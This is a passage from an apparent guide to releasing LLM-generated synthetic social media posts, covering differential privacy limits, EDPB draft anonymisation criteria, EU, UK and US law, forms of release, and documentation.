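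All five summaries come from the real post and would not exist without it. If the farrier's post produces five summaries about a tradesperson who fell behind on rent after a divorce, the noise affects which one the method uses, but all five describe the farrier's situation. Differential privacy requires the published text to be almost as likely with or without the post, so the dataset as a whole does not have the guarantee.

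This also explains why epsilon hardly affects the results. At epsilon 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 4.8, while the scores can differ by at most 1, so the method picks one of five similar summaries almost at random.

The paper gives an example of a synthetic post generated without noise. The real post describes twin sisters, one with an autistic daughter, who became homeless after falling a month behind on rent. The synthetic version turns the twins into children but keeps the sister, the daughter's autism, the homelessness and the month of unpaid rent, so a relative could well recognise the family.

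The guarantee also doesn't cover the filtering steps. The filter that removes close matches uses the source posts without adding noise. The filter that removes easily predicted posts accounts for much of the method's success against membership attacks. In one test without privacy noise, an attack on posts written by Phi-4 scored a perfect 100 before this filter was applied and 47.5 afterward, which is close to guessing. That attack relies on the same signal that the filter removes, so the result is weaker evidence of protection against other attacks.

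Ma and Rajtmajer say that the formal guarantee applies to choosing the summary, and they present the filters as additional safeguards tested by experiment. But they compare their method with noisy fine-tuning and voting at "matched" privacy guarantees, which is misleading because those methods' guarantees cover every use of the source posts. For this reason, Sun and colleagues left out methods that turn each real post into one synthetic post. Such a method can be differentially private only if it adds enough noise to make the farrier's synthetic post look much like anyone else's.

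For a team that needs a differential privacy guarantee, the voting results are the most encouraging in the table. Voting beat the summary method with both larger models when epsilon was set. It also did better with noise than without, but noise adds no information, so differences between the runs probably contributed. The GPT-2 results are a hard test of fine-tuning, because the model dates from 2019 and was fine-tuned on only about 9,000 posts.

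### Choosing settings and avoiding common errors

Ponomareva and colleagues consider an epsilon of up to 1 strong protection and up to 10 reasonable, assuming the guarantee covers everything a user contributed. Above 10, they consider the formal guarantee weak or meaningless on its own. Their middle range is generous, since they also call protection at epsilon 10 "formally almost vacuous" and strongly encourage attack tests and the removal of names and numbers at that level. For posts about films, an epsilon of 8 may be acceptable if audits find no leaks. For the nurses' forum, the team should aim for about 1 and accept less realistic posts, or not publish posts at all.

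Two datasets with the same epsilon may also offer different levels of protection. Some papers define neighbouring datasets by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one, which makes the guarantee about twice as strong for the same epsilon. A useful privacy statement therefore gives epsilon, delta, what counts as a record, and the definition of neighbouring datasets.

Mistakes in the software can invalidate a guarantee without any visible sign. These are some of the errors that Ponomareva and colleagues warn about in fine-tuning:

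- To save time, training software often packs several short texts into one example. Social media posts are so short that this could combine dozens of users, or split one post between two examples. Ponomareva and colleagues advise turning packing off when using standard privacy tools.
- The usual calculation assumes that the software selects each record independently for every batch. Most programs shuffle the data and work through it in order instead, and the true epsilon can then be up to four times the reported one.
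- Some models contain parts that make the treatment of one post depend on the others in its batch. Clipping each post's gradient then no longer limits that post's influence. Mixture-of-experts models, which send words to different parts of the network, can have this problem if they try to balance the load across a batch.

A canary audit can sometimes expose such errors. Another common mistake lowers the quality of the posts without weakening the privacy guarantee. Noisy training usually needs much larger batches and a different learning rate than ordinary fine-tuning, but teams often reuse the ordinary settings and then conclude that privacy made the model useless.

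### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what the synthetic posts reveal from the source data, but not what they reveal from the model's earlier training. If the nurses' forum was public, its posts may have been in the language model's pretraining data, the huge body of text used for its initial training. The model could then repeat a nurse's post even if the team set epsilon to 0.5.

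Protected synthetic data may also look better than it is if the model saw the original posts in pretraining. Sun and colleagues found 9.5% of the PsyTAR posts in a public web collection that they used as a stand-in for Llama's training data, even though researchers must sign an agreement to get PsyTAR. This overlap may partly explain why voting did so well on PsyTAR. Across their datasets, more overlap went with better synthetic text. In a controlled test with OLMo-2, a model whose training data is public, more overlap improved classifiers by up to 3.4%.

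In a few narrow ranges, their membership attack on the PsyTAR posts succeeded more often than an epsilon of 0.5 should allow. The model may have seen the posts in pretraining, but the estimates rest on few cases, so the result could also be chance. A team can reduce the pretraining problem by using a model whose training ended before people wrote the posts. Ma and Rajtmajer did this for most of their Reddit data by collecting posts from January 2024 onwards. Newer models are trained on more recent text, so a team may have to use an older one.

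Facts that several users mention get weaker protection. If a farrier and four customers all post about the farrier's divorce, removing the farrier's posts still leaves four accounts of it. An epsilon of 1 for each user becomes 5 for the fact, and the limit on how confident an attacker who starts at even odds can become rises from 73% to 99.3%. Gossip, family illnesses and local scandals are especially exposed. Removing names from the posts beforehand helps a little.

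The noise that hides one person can also hide a small group. If three farriers post on a forum of 10,000 people, their votes will probably be lost in the noise, and the synthetic posts will miss whatever is particular to farriers. Raising epsilon would bring some of it back, but would weaken the protection for the three people it describes. For a study of a rare illness or a forum with 40 members, no setting is likely to give both useful posts and meaningful protection, so it may be better to publish counts or a written summary.

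The stated epsilon also covers only the uses of the data that the team included in the calculation. If a team trains 20 versions at epsilon 2, compares each with the real posts, and publishes the best, simple addition gives a total that could be as high as 40 before counting the comparisons. A more careful calculation would usually give less. The team can avoid much of this increase by choosing its settings on similar public posts, or by reserving part of the total epsilon for selection. For example, it could use an epsilon of 9 for fine-tuning and 1 for selecting the most realistic results, for a total of 10.

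Later releases also add to the total epsilon. If a team publishes a new dataset every month at epsilon 1, the guarantee for someone who posts all year may have weakened to epsilon 12 by December. Tracking this requires a record of whose posts went into which release, and for the nurses' forum that record would be a list of people with addictions.

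## Deciding whether the finished dataset is still personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so anyone may reuse and share an anonymous synthetic dataset without a legal basis. If the synthetic posts are still personal data, publishing them is a further use of the source users' data, and the duties that applied to the original posts also apply to the synthetic ones. Whether the synthetic posts are personal data depends on a legal test, for which attack tests and privacy guarantees provide evidence.

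The EDPB's Guidelines 02/2026 are the most detailed guidance on that test. They are still a draft, which was open for comment until 30 October 2026. In *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), Sidley points out that most of the text in such drafts usually stays the same after consultation, so it makes sense to work from this one now. A team that judged a dataset anonymous under the previous guidance, from 2014, does not have to repeat the assessment.

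### The two legal questions

Under the draft, data is personal if it relates to a person who is identified or identifiable, and anonymous otherwise.

Information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. A post about a nurse's night shifts relates to the nurse through its content. The EDPB's example of purpose is a car's service record that an employer uses to judge a mechanic. Its example of effect is taxi location data that a company collects to plan routes but that also shows when drivers take breaks.

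Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which can be done without a name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person fits. Similarly, linking a synthetic post to a forum nickname probably identifies the member, because anyone who makes the link can then message, harass or ban that person.

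For the dataset not to count as personal data, the risk of identifying someone from it must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. The risk depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time needed, the available technology and any other information they could get. A method does not count if it would take disproportionate effort or if the law effectively prevents its use.

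The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU Court of Justice confirmed this in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, argued that coded data is always personal data because someone can match the codes to people.

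The Court rejected that argument. In the full judgment, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, it held that the comments were personal data for the SRB but might not be for Deloitte. They could be non-personal for Deloitte only if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information.

The judgment also makes the first question easier to answer for real social media posts. A lower court had required the supervisor to examine the content, purpose and effect of the comments before concluding that they related to their writers. The Court of Justice held that this was unnecessary for personal opinions, which are closely linked to the people who hold them. Most posts express some opinion or experience, so they nearly always relate to whoever wrote them. It is much less clear whether a post still relates to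 its writer after a model has rewritten it.

### Why open publication is harder to justify

EDPS v SRB is most useful to a team that gives its dataset to one independent institute, because the team can then examine what that institute could find out. It helps much less with open publication, because the EDPB assesses anonymity from the perspective of everyone for whom the data is supposed to be anonymous. For a public dataset, that includes anyone who might download it.

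An earlier case, OC v Commission, shows how hard it can be to prevent someone from being identified. In 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office published a press release accusing a Greek scientist of misusing a research grant. It did not name her, but it gave her gender, nationality and profession, and described her as young. It also put the grant at about 1.1 million euros, named the funding agency, and mentioned that her father worked at the Greek university that hosted the project. A German journalist identified her and published her name on Twitter.

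A lower court held that the press release contained no personal data, partly because an average reader could not have identified the scientist. The EU Court of Justice disagreed in *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024). People in her field could have recognised her from the combination of details. Other readers could have looked through descriptions of about 70 projects in Greece on the agency's website to identify her, and the Court did not consider this a disproportionate effort. It also held that she did not have to prove that anyone had actually identified her.

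The farrier in Brackwater would be easier to find than the scientist, because a single search for farriers there would be enough. A post about late rent gives journalists less reason to look than an accusation of fraud does, but the EDPB advises against relying on a supposed lack of motivation, because motives are hard to assess and may change, and people can also identify someone by accident.

The EDPB lists friends, partners, colleagues, neighbours, journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals among the people who may be relevant, though not all of them matter in every case. In one of its examples, a research institute holds a table of patients' diagnoses with their sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. A friend who knew that a patient was in the table might work out the diagnosis. The institute may disregard such friends because it keeps the table secure,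 and even a leak would be extremely unlikely to reach them. It could no longer make that argument if it put the table online.

A team also cannot defend publication on the grounds that it could not identify anyone itself. If it makes the data available to people who have the means to identify someone, the data is personal for those people and, indirectly, for the team.

Making users promise on the download page not to identify anyone does not solve the problem either. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition. Such a ban can support technical measures if it is reliable, verifiable and enforceable, but a team can hardly verify what thousands of unknown downloaders do. Even a legal prohibition carries less weight if evidence shows that people ignore it, for example because nobody enforces it or because breaking it is profitable.

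### Applying the three criteria to one post

The draft has three criteria for testing anonymity, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meets all three can be presumed anonymous. They give quite different results for two synthetic posts:

- **The nurse:** "night four on the ward and now the vending machine has given up too 🙃 #nurselife", which a model wrote after reading several people's posts.
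- **The farrier:** "I'm the one person shoeing horses round Brackwater. My marriage ended in spring and the landlord's owed eight weeks", which a model wrote from one person's post.

Data meets the No Record Isolation criterion if it contains no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single individual. If only the facts in a post count as attributes, the first post passes, because many nurses work several nights in a row. The second fails, because it describes the only farrier in a named town. If the exact wording also counts, nearly every post is unique and nearly every text dataset fails. A cautious team would assume that its posts fail this criterion and focus on whether their uniqueness could identify anyone. *Anonymisation After SRB*, in the newsletter digidata, similarly argues that unique records in general matter if their uniqueness lets someone distinguish a person and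 treat that person differently.

No Linkage requires that nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset, as Inside Privacy explains in *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes an example from the draft in which a board game shop removes names from its purchase records, but customers also list the games they own on a public website. If someone can match the purchase records to those lists, the shop's data fails No Linkage.

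According to the EDPB, data is likely to pass this test if nobody has recorded the same information elsewhere, as with answers to an opinion survey that asks for no demographic details. Synthetic posts are less likely to pass because their source posts are on a platform, and often in archives too. The result therefore depends on how much the synthetic post differs from its sources. The vending machine post is probably too general and too mixed to match to any one nurse, but a search or a language model could match the farrier's post to the original. Changing a few details may not be enough, because the EDPB warns that it is hard to tell when inaccuracies are large enough to prevent a match.

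The No Inference criterion concerns conclusions that are specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it is about one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the dataset, and could not have come from general knowledge. Someone might conclude from the statement "green is a popular colour" that a man called Connor likes green. That conclusion is specific but not meaningful, because it comes from a fact about people in general. The vending machine post supports the conclusion that night shifts are tiresome, which is equally harmless. The farrier's customers could learn from his post that he owes rent, so the post fails the criterion.

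The EDPB explicitly applies this criterion to synthetic data, giving the example of someone who queries the data using facts they already know to learn something new about a person. Learning that a person was included in the source data can also be a meaningful inference. If a supposedly anonymous dataset drawn from a rowing club's records shows that Alex was included, it reveals that Alex belongs to the club. Revealing that someone belongs to the forum for nurses with addictions would be far more damaging.

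An attack that reliably identifies even one person is enough to make the dataset personal data, but the attacker must have grounds for confidence in the result. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees, gets one right, and cannot tell which one. That attack is not effective enough to break the criterion. By the same reasoning, an authorship classifier that is correct about a fifth of the time does not by itself make a dataset personal data, but it would if the attacker could tell which guesses to trust.

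### Applying them to a synthetic user with 30 posts

Suppose a team instead publishes 30 synthetic posts under one invented username, all modelled on the same nurse. The draft defines a record as everything in the dataset known to relate to the same individual, so the 30 posts form a single record.

| Criterion | One blended post | 30 posts modelled on one person |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | May pass if only the facts count | Almost certain to fail |
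| No Linkage | Likely to pass if no source post stands out | Likely to fail if the main facts and habits survive |
| No Inference | Likely to pass if the content is general | Likely to fail if the posts together reveal a workplace, routine or illness |

None of the 30 posts has to be revealing by itself. One might mention a ferry to work, another a hospital canteen and a third a daughter's school play. In a similar example from the EDPB, an app company removes direct identifiers from users' location data but keeps a 24-hour track for each user. A track that is in one residential building every night and one commercial building every working day reveals where the person lives and works.

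The team might cite another of the EDPB's examples, in which a cinema asks each customer 30 free-text questions. As PPC Land reports, nearly every set of answers is unique, but the data can still be anonymous because nothing connects the answers to an identifiable person. The 30 synthetic posts look much like those answers, but the cinema's customers have not published their answers online under their usual nicknames, whereas the nurse's posts are, or once were, on the forum.

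The assessment would be different if each of the 30 posts drew on different source users. Anyone who combined the posts under the invented username would then get a false profile, because the facts in it were not all true of any one person. That is much safer, although each post still has to pass the assessment on its own. The team should also explain how it built the accounts, or readers may mistake the false profile for a disguised real one.

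### Comparing results with and without one person's data

It is often hard to tell whether an inference depends on one person's data or on a general pattern. Ideally, the EDPB would have the team trace how the inference arises. A team that prompted a model can do this fairly well if it recorded which source posts went into each prompt. If tracing is impossible, as it often is with a fine-tuned model, the team can regenerate the dataset without the person's data and compare the two versions.

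Suppose the same procedure generates two sets of synthetic posts, one from the full source data and one from that data without anything about a farrier. If a reader can conclude from the first set, but not the second, that the farrier owes rent, the conclusion depends on his data. If both sets equally support the conclusion that tradespeople in small towns often fall behind on rent, that conclusion is general knowledge, even if a reader applies it to him.

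A language model's output varies from run to run, so one pair of datasets can differ by chance, and a sensible version of the test generates several datasets under each condition. Suppose nine of ten datasets generated with the farrier's posts reveal his debt, and none of the ten generated without them does. That would be strong evidence that the debt came from his posts. If two of the ten generated with his posts revealed it and one of the ten generated without them did, the test would have shown very little.

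The comparison closely resembles a membership test that uses reference models trained with and without a canary. But a membership attack can succeed on faint traces that reveal only that a person's data was included, whereas the EDPB's test is whether a particular meaningful conclusion about someone depends on their data.

Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, but it covers every possible result in advance, whereas the EDPB's test checks one conclusion about one person after the team has generated the posts. A small epsilon that covers all of a user's posts is therefore good evidence that the dataset supports few such conclusions. It does not settle the legal question, for two reasons.

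The EDPB's version removes all data relating to the farrier, including what others wrote, whereas user-level differential privacy normally covers only the farrier's own account.

The model may also have learned about the farrier in pretraining. His debt could then appear with or without his posts in the source data, and the comparison would suggest that the source data was not responsible. But a published post that truthfully describes the only farrier in Brackwater still relates to him through its content, wherever the model learned about him.

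If a team has deleted the original posts and can neither trace the inference nor repeat the generation, the EDPB also lets it show that someone could have reached the same conclusion from general knowledge. A team can show this for the conclusion about tradespeople and their rent, but cannot for a fact about one farrier's landlord.

### When a criterion fails or only some people are identifiable

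A dataset that fails one of the criteria is not automatically personal data. What the team does next depends on which criterion failed:

1. If a record is unique, the team checks whether anyone could use it, with other available information, to single out a person. The cinema survey survives at this stage.
2. If a record links to another dataset, the team checks whether the linked record identifies anyone. If it does not, the team combines the two and applies the criteria again.
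3. If a specific and meaningful inference is possible in theory, the team checks whether anyone who might have the dataset could actually make it.

In the draft's contextual approach, a team assesses what each likely holder of the data could do. The draft also offers a simplified approach, in which the team ignores differences between holders and checks only whether the methods could work for anyone. A team can start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one if it finds a problem. Switching helps less than usual for an openly published dataset, because the likely holders already include almost everyone.

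It can still rule out attacks that need information only the team has, such as the record of which source posts went into each prompt, which an attacker could use to trace a synthetic post to the originals. In an example from the EDPB, a media company keeps similar information on servers with outdated security, and hackers have broken into comparable companies. The shared data would not be anonymous for hackers who could reach those servers. Similarly, a synthetic dataset that passed every test might not be anonymous if the team stored its prompt records carelessly.

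The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous as a whole only if the protection works for everyone in it. If a team publishes 10,000 synthetic posts and 12 of them identify someone, it must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless it handles those 12 posts separately. Sidley reads the EDPB's draft as assessing each record individually, which sounds more lenient. The two readings agree if the team keeps the 12 posts separate from the rest, but releasing them all in one public file does not keep them separate.

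The team should remove or rewrite the 12 posts before release and test again. That is enough only if the team checked all 10,000 posts. If it found 12 in a random sample of 1,000, the full dataset probably contains about 120, and the team should change how it generates posts.

### Posts with altered or invented facts

Many generation methods protect people by changing facts, which raises the question of whether a changed post still relates to its source user. Suppose a model turns the farrier into a roofer in Millford but keeps the divorce and the unpaid rent. The story still comes from the farrier, and one could argue that the post expresses his experience. EDPS v SRB gives this argument some support because the Court treated opinions as closely linked to the people who hold them. But that case concerned comments people had actually written, and the Court did not decide whether the link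 survives when a machine rewrites the text and changes the speaker.

Whether this post relates to the farrier hardly matters, because nobody can identify him from a divorced roofer in Millford. The post is therefore anonymous for the public. This changes if readers can reverse the alterations. If the team replaced Brackwater with Millford throughout the dataset, someone who recognised one post would know which town all the other Millford posts came from. Choosing a new replacement for each unlinked post avoids this problem.

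Changing only the sensitive details in a post is more dangerous than changing only the identifying ones. Suppose a user posts about his debts and mentions that he is the only farrier in Brackwater, and the model keeps his job and town but replaces the debts with a drinking problem. The synthetic post no longer reveals his debts, but his neighbours will recognise him and may believe the drinking problem is real.

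Such a post is probably still personal data. European regulators took the view in 2007 that information does not have to be true to be personal data, and the GDPR's duty of accuracy and right to correction would make little sense if false information fell outside the law. The EDPB does judge attacks by whether they produce accurate results, but the neighbours have accurately identified the farrier, even though they wrongly conclude that he drinks.

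Labelling the dataset as synthetic helps a team argue that it claimed nothing about anyone, especially if the label explains that the model invented facts. But a reader who knows the posts imitate real users, and who sees that the town and occupation are right, has some reason to think the rest is right too. People may also copy a post without its label.

The danger of mixing true and false details has already arisen in practice. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data-protection regulator about ChatGPT output that falsely described a Norwegian man as having murdered two of his sons. The output also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. He had asked about himself by name, which makes identification much easier than in most synthetic datasets.

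People may also have claims outside data-protection law. In OC v Commission, the scientist complained that the press release contained false statements as well as personal data. The EU Court of Justice held that the lower court had wrongly rejected her claim about the presumption of innocence on the ground that readers could not identify her. Defamation law can also apply to fiction. In 1910 the House of Lords upheld damages for a barrister named Artemus Jones after a newspaper printed a story about a churchwarden of that name and his life with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said it had invented the character. Calling a character invented is not a complete defence, although English law now also requires proof of serious harm, and rules differ between countries.

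When a team alters posts, it should therefore change identifying details before sensitive ones. Changing "farrier" and "Brackwater" protects the source user even if the debt stays. If the team changes only the debt, he can still be identified, and he may be worse off than if it had published the true details.

### Whether synthetic data is anonymous by definition

A synthetic dataset can contain a source post word for word, so being synthetic probably does not stop it from being personal data. Some people argue that synthetic data is never personal because the people in it do not exist. Article 59 of the EU's AI Act gives this view some support, because it refers to "anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data", which seems to treat synthetic data as a kind of non-personal data. More plausibly, the article means only synthetic data that really is non-personal, since nothing in it suggests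 that lawmakers meant to exempt datasets that reproduce real posts.

The opposite view is that anything a team makes from personal data remains personal data. This would prevent anyone from escaping the law by running posts through a model, but it would also cover national unemployment figures, which statisticians calculate from records about individuals. *NON-PERSONAL DATA IS NOT ONE THING*, by digidata, rejects both positions. It treats "synthetic" as a description of how someone made the data, not as evidence that the data is private. Personal origins are a reason to test the finished dataset, but they do not settle whether it is personal data. The article would also tie each finding of anonymity to a particular version of the dataset and a particular group of recipients, and would require broader evidence for a public release.

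This middle position fits the EDPB's draft best. Stephenson Harwood, in *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), also reads the draft as a warning to organisations that assume a model's output is anonymous. The position takes more work to apply than the two simpler rules because each dataset needs its own assessment, and unlike under those rules, people can still disagree about borderline cases.

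### The proposal to change the definition of personal data

The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package of amendments, would also write a version of the SRB ruling into the GDPR. According to the National Law Review, under the new text information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no realistic means of identifying the person, even if someone else could.

The proposal's most important clause for dataset publishers provides that data would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone. A team that had deleted its source posts could then make an argument that fails under EDPS v SRB, namely that its synthetic dataset was not personal data in its own hands, even if it published the dataset to people who could recognise the farrier.

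In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the proposal went beyond the Court's ruling, PPC Land reports. They singled out the clause about later recipients. They are right about the ruling, although lawmakers are free to change the law that the Court interpreted.

EU governments have since declined to support the new definition. The Council of the EU, which represents them, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. The European Parliament must also agree to the final law, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign site. The Commission's definition could still return in the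 negotiations, but a team publishing now should follow the existing one.

### How British and American tests compare

UK data protection law also excludes anonymous information, and the ICO takes a similarly relative view. Under its March 2025 anonymisation guidance, information is anonymous only if the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote". The ICO also looks at singling out, linking and inference. Its guidance on synthetic data focuses on whether someone could infer the original personal data from the synthetic version.

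In the motivated intruder test, the ICO's best-known tool, the intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify the individuals but has no prior knowledge of them. The intruder can search the internet, use libraries and public records, and ask people questions, but normally has no specialist skills and does not break the law. A team can run the test by giving a few colleagues a sample of the posts and a day to find the people behind them.

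An intruder without prior knowledge is less likely to identify a source user than some of the people on the EDPB's list. A colleague on the same ward might recognise the story in the vending machine post even if a stranger could not trace it. A British team should therefore also consider people who know the source users, especially for sensitive subjects. A realistic test today would also let the intruder use an AI agent.

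Britain also makes re-identification a criminal offence, which EU law does not. Section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 forbids people to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller that de-identified it, although there are defences, including one for testing. This gives a British team a better argument that lawful users will not try to re-identify people than a promise on a download page would, but it is unlikely to deter someone abroad whom the British authorities cannot reach.

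American state laws use the term "de-identified" and rely much more on promises:

| | Standard | Role of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft guidelines | The risk of identification is insignificant | Support technical measures, but do not count as a legal ban |
| UK guidance | The risk of identification is sufficiently remote | Support other measures |
| California | Nobody can reasonably use the data to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one | Required with every recipient |
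| Virginia | Nobody can reasonably link the data to an identifiable person or their device | Required with every recipient |

In both states, a company must also take reasonable measures to keep the data de-identified and publicly commit not to re-identify it. California lets the company attempt re-identification to test its de-identification process. In Virginia, a company that discloses the data must monitor whether recipients keep their contractual promises.

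California's standard is closer than Virginia's to the EDPB's because it covers inference as well as linking. A synthetic post that let a landlord infer a particular tenant's illness could fail California's test even if it linked to no other record. Virginia's wording leaves more room to argue that such a post is de-identified.

Open publication is difficult under both state tests because anonymous downloaders don't sign a contract. A licence that people must accept before downloading might count as one, but someone who gets a copy from another website may never see it. The problem mainly affects companies that model synthetic posts on posts from members-only groups, since most universities and most public posts fall outside these laws.

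## Choosing the form of release and maintaining it

Whether a synthetic dataset is anonymous depends partly on who can access it. A team can therefore lower the risk by restricting access as well as by changing the posts.

### Six forms of release

| Form | Risks it lowers | Cost to other researchers | What the team cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | None beyond the protection in the posts themselves | None | Every copy anyone has made |
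| Download under a research licence | Careless and commercial reuse | Small, though it shuts out companies | Copies held by people who ignore the licence |
| Access on application | Use by people with no research purpose | Paperwork, delay and often a university post | Copies that a recipient keeps or leaks |
| Secure environment | Copying, and attacks that need outside data | Limited software, and checks on everything they take out | What users have read, and results they have exported |
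| Code or prompts without data | Exposure through the synthetic posts | They need source posts of their own | Any real detail left in the prompts |
| No release | All exposure through publication | They can neither check nor reuse the dataset | The loss of the material, if the originals disappear |

An open download suits posts that would be harmless whoever obtained them. A research licence adds less protection than it seems to. Jangra and colleagues offer their r/lgbt dataset free for non-commercial research, which may discourage companies from building products on it but would not stop a curious acquaintance of one of the 400 source users from downloading it.

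If people must apply for access, the team knows who has the data and can contact them later. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of recordings for testing deepfake detectors, will be available only to verified academic researchers who sign an agreement not to share the files. Its makers will record who receives the data, number each version, and tell recipients to delete the data of anyone who withdraws, though they acknowledge that they cannot recall copies.

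Restricting who receives a dataset does not limit what other data the recipients can compare it with. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) points out that, with genetic data, excluding a person's relatives from the recipients does not rule out the use of the relatives' DNA to identify that person. Similarly, an approved researcher could compare synthetic posts with an archive of the original forum.

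A secure environment can prevent that comparison if users cannot bring in other texts or take the posts out, but outsiders may still see the data. In the EDPB's patient-records example, the research institute assumes that even its well-protected table may leak over a long period, so it considers hackers and accidental recipients as well as its own staff.

Synthetic posts can be worth releasing even in a secure environment where the team could give outside users the real ones. The platform may forbid sharing the real posts in any setting, and a leak of synthetic posts should do less harm. Outside users can also develop their analysis on the synthetic posts, then have the team run the finished code on the real ones and return only results it has checked.

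Releasing only code works best when other teams have similar posts of their own. Jangra and colleagues describe an earlier project that published a script for generating synthetic Reddit posts instead of a full dataset. The script needs example posts to start from, and the project supplied five for the education category. A team that releases prompts should replace any real posts in them with invented ones.

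### How a million Bluesky posts came and went

404 Media's *Someone Made a Dataset of One Million Bluesky Posts* (2024) reports that Daniel van Strien of Hugging Face announced a dataset of one million Bluesky posts, including each post's author and time of posting, at 13:50 UTC on 26 November 2024. Hundreds of people replied in anger. *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* reports that some accused him of theft and privacy violations, and that there were death threats. He removed the data and apologised on 27 November, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). A dataset's team may therefore have less than a day to respond to objections, and should decide before release who can take the data down.

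Van Strien's withdrawal of his dataset drew more attention to the idea of compiling such datasets. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* describes new collections of two million, eight million and 298 million posts that other people uploaded within about a week, some to taunt users who had complained. The file names in the smallest, alpindale's *two-million-bluesky-posts*, are dated 27 November, the day van Strien withdrew his. That set was still online at least three months later. In December an account called Aranym added sets of 30, 40 and 50 million posts.

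None of this proves that the original file survived, though anyone who downloaded it that day may still have it. The evidence of copying is better for the two-million-post set. Another account, Eden's Gate, uploaded a duplicate called *Bluesky-2M-backup*, which was still available about five months later. Its description credits Dale as curator and requires users to comply with Bluesky's terms of service, but the page also carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. Someone who downloads such a copy may not know which conditions apply.

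Older image datasets show that data can stay in use long after it is withdrawn. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites research finding that MS-Celeb-1M (photographs of faces) and DukeMTMC (camera footage of people on a university campus) remained available through file-sharing sites and modified versions, and that people used them hundreds of times in the months after their makers withdrew them. Use may eventually fade. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count, though neither count could include private use.

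A synthetic dataset might provoke less anger than van Strien's Bluesky dataset, which contained real posts with their authors' identities. But users also objected to the lack of consent, and that objection applies to synthetic data too. 404 Media contrasts van Strien's dataset with an anonymised research collection of 235 million Bluesky posts whose makers explained how people could ask to be left out. A team can go further by inviting objections before it generates any synthetic data.

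### What to publish with the posts

Other researchers need enough information to judge what the dataset is good for and how far to trust its protection. The documentation should cover:

- the kind of platform, the period, how the team chose the source posts, and what it did about deleted posts and closed accounts;
- the model and version, the prompts without real examples, the settings, and any filtering or editing by hand;
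- each privacy test, what the simulated attacker knew, how many posts or users the test covered, and the error rates;
- any differential privacy guarantee and what it covers;
- known gaps, permitted uses, a version number, a contact address and the date of the next review.

Jangra and colleagues do much of this. They print their prompts, give the models' settings, and report how many posts were left after filtering. They also disclose that Llama 3's posts mention age too often, and gender, sexuality and family too rarely. Anyone using those posts to estimate how often people reveal each kind of detail would get the wrong answer.

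The test of the synthetic sets' usefulness is hard to interpret. A classifier that labels the personal details in a post was 64% to 65% accurate with the synthetic sets, compared with 68% with the real posts. But each classifier appears to have been tested on posts from the same set it was trained on. If so, the test did not measure how well a classifier trained on synthetic posts would detect disclosures in real ones. Documentation should state which posts the team used for training and which for testing.

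Some of this information can also expose people. The team may need to describe a sensitive forum in general terms and keep the exact sampling rules private. The team should also mark every row as synthetic, since people often copy individual posts without the documentation.

### What to withhold

The team should never publish the record of which source posts went into each prompt, because it links the synthetic posts to their originals. A team that keeps the record to handle removal requests should encrypt it, store it apart from the dataset and set a date for deleting it.

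Groupings by source user need the same care, because several posts together reveal far more than one. A team can disclose a grouping by accident through sequential row numbers, time stamps or the order of the file. If it generated three versions of each source post, each with a different model, as Jangra and colleagues did, it should also shuffle the file and avoid matching identifiers across the three sets. Otherwise an attacker can compare the versions and see which details appear in all three.

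A model fine-tuned on the posts usually leaks more private information than the text it generates does, so the team should normally withhold the model. An exception is a model trained with a strong differential privacy guarantee for each user, because the guarantee covers both the model and its output.

### Impact assessment and ethics review

A team that assessed the risks of collecting posts has to reassess them before it releases anything, because publication exposes people to different readers. The EDPB has drafted a form for such assessments, EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). Its heading for secondary uses of the data is a natural place to describe the synthetic dataset. According to EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), an explanatory document accompanies the form.

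The assessment should cover more than whether someone can identify a source user. In its research draft, the EDPB tells researchers to consider discrimination, stigma, defamation and harm to relatives and friends. A dataset about addiction among nurses could harm nurses as a group even if it exposed no individual, for example if employers used it to justify searching staff lockers. Neither differential privacy nor removing names would prevent this.

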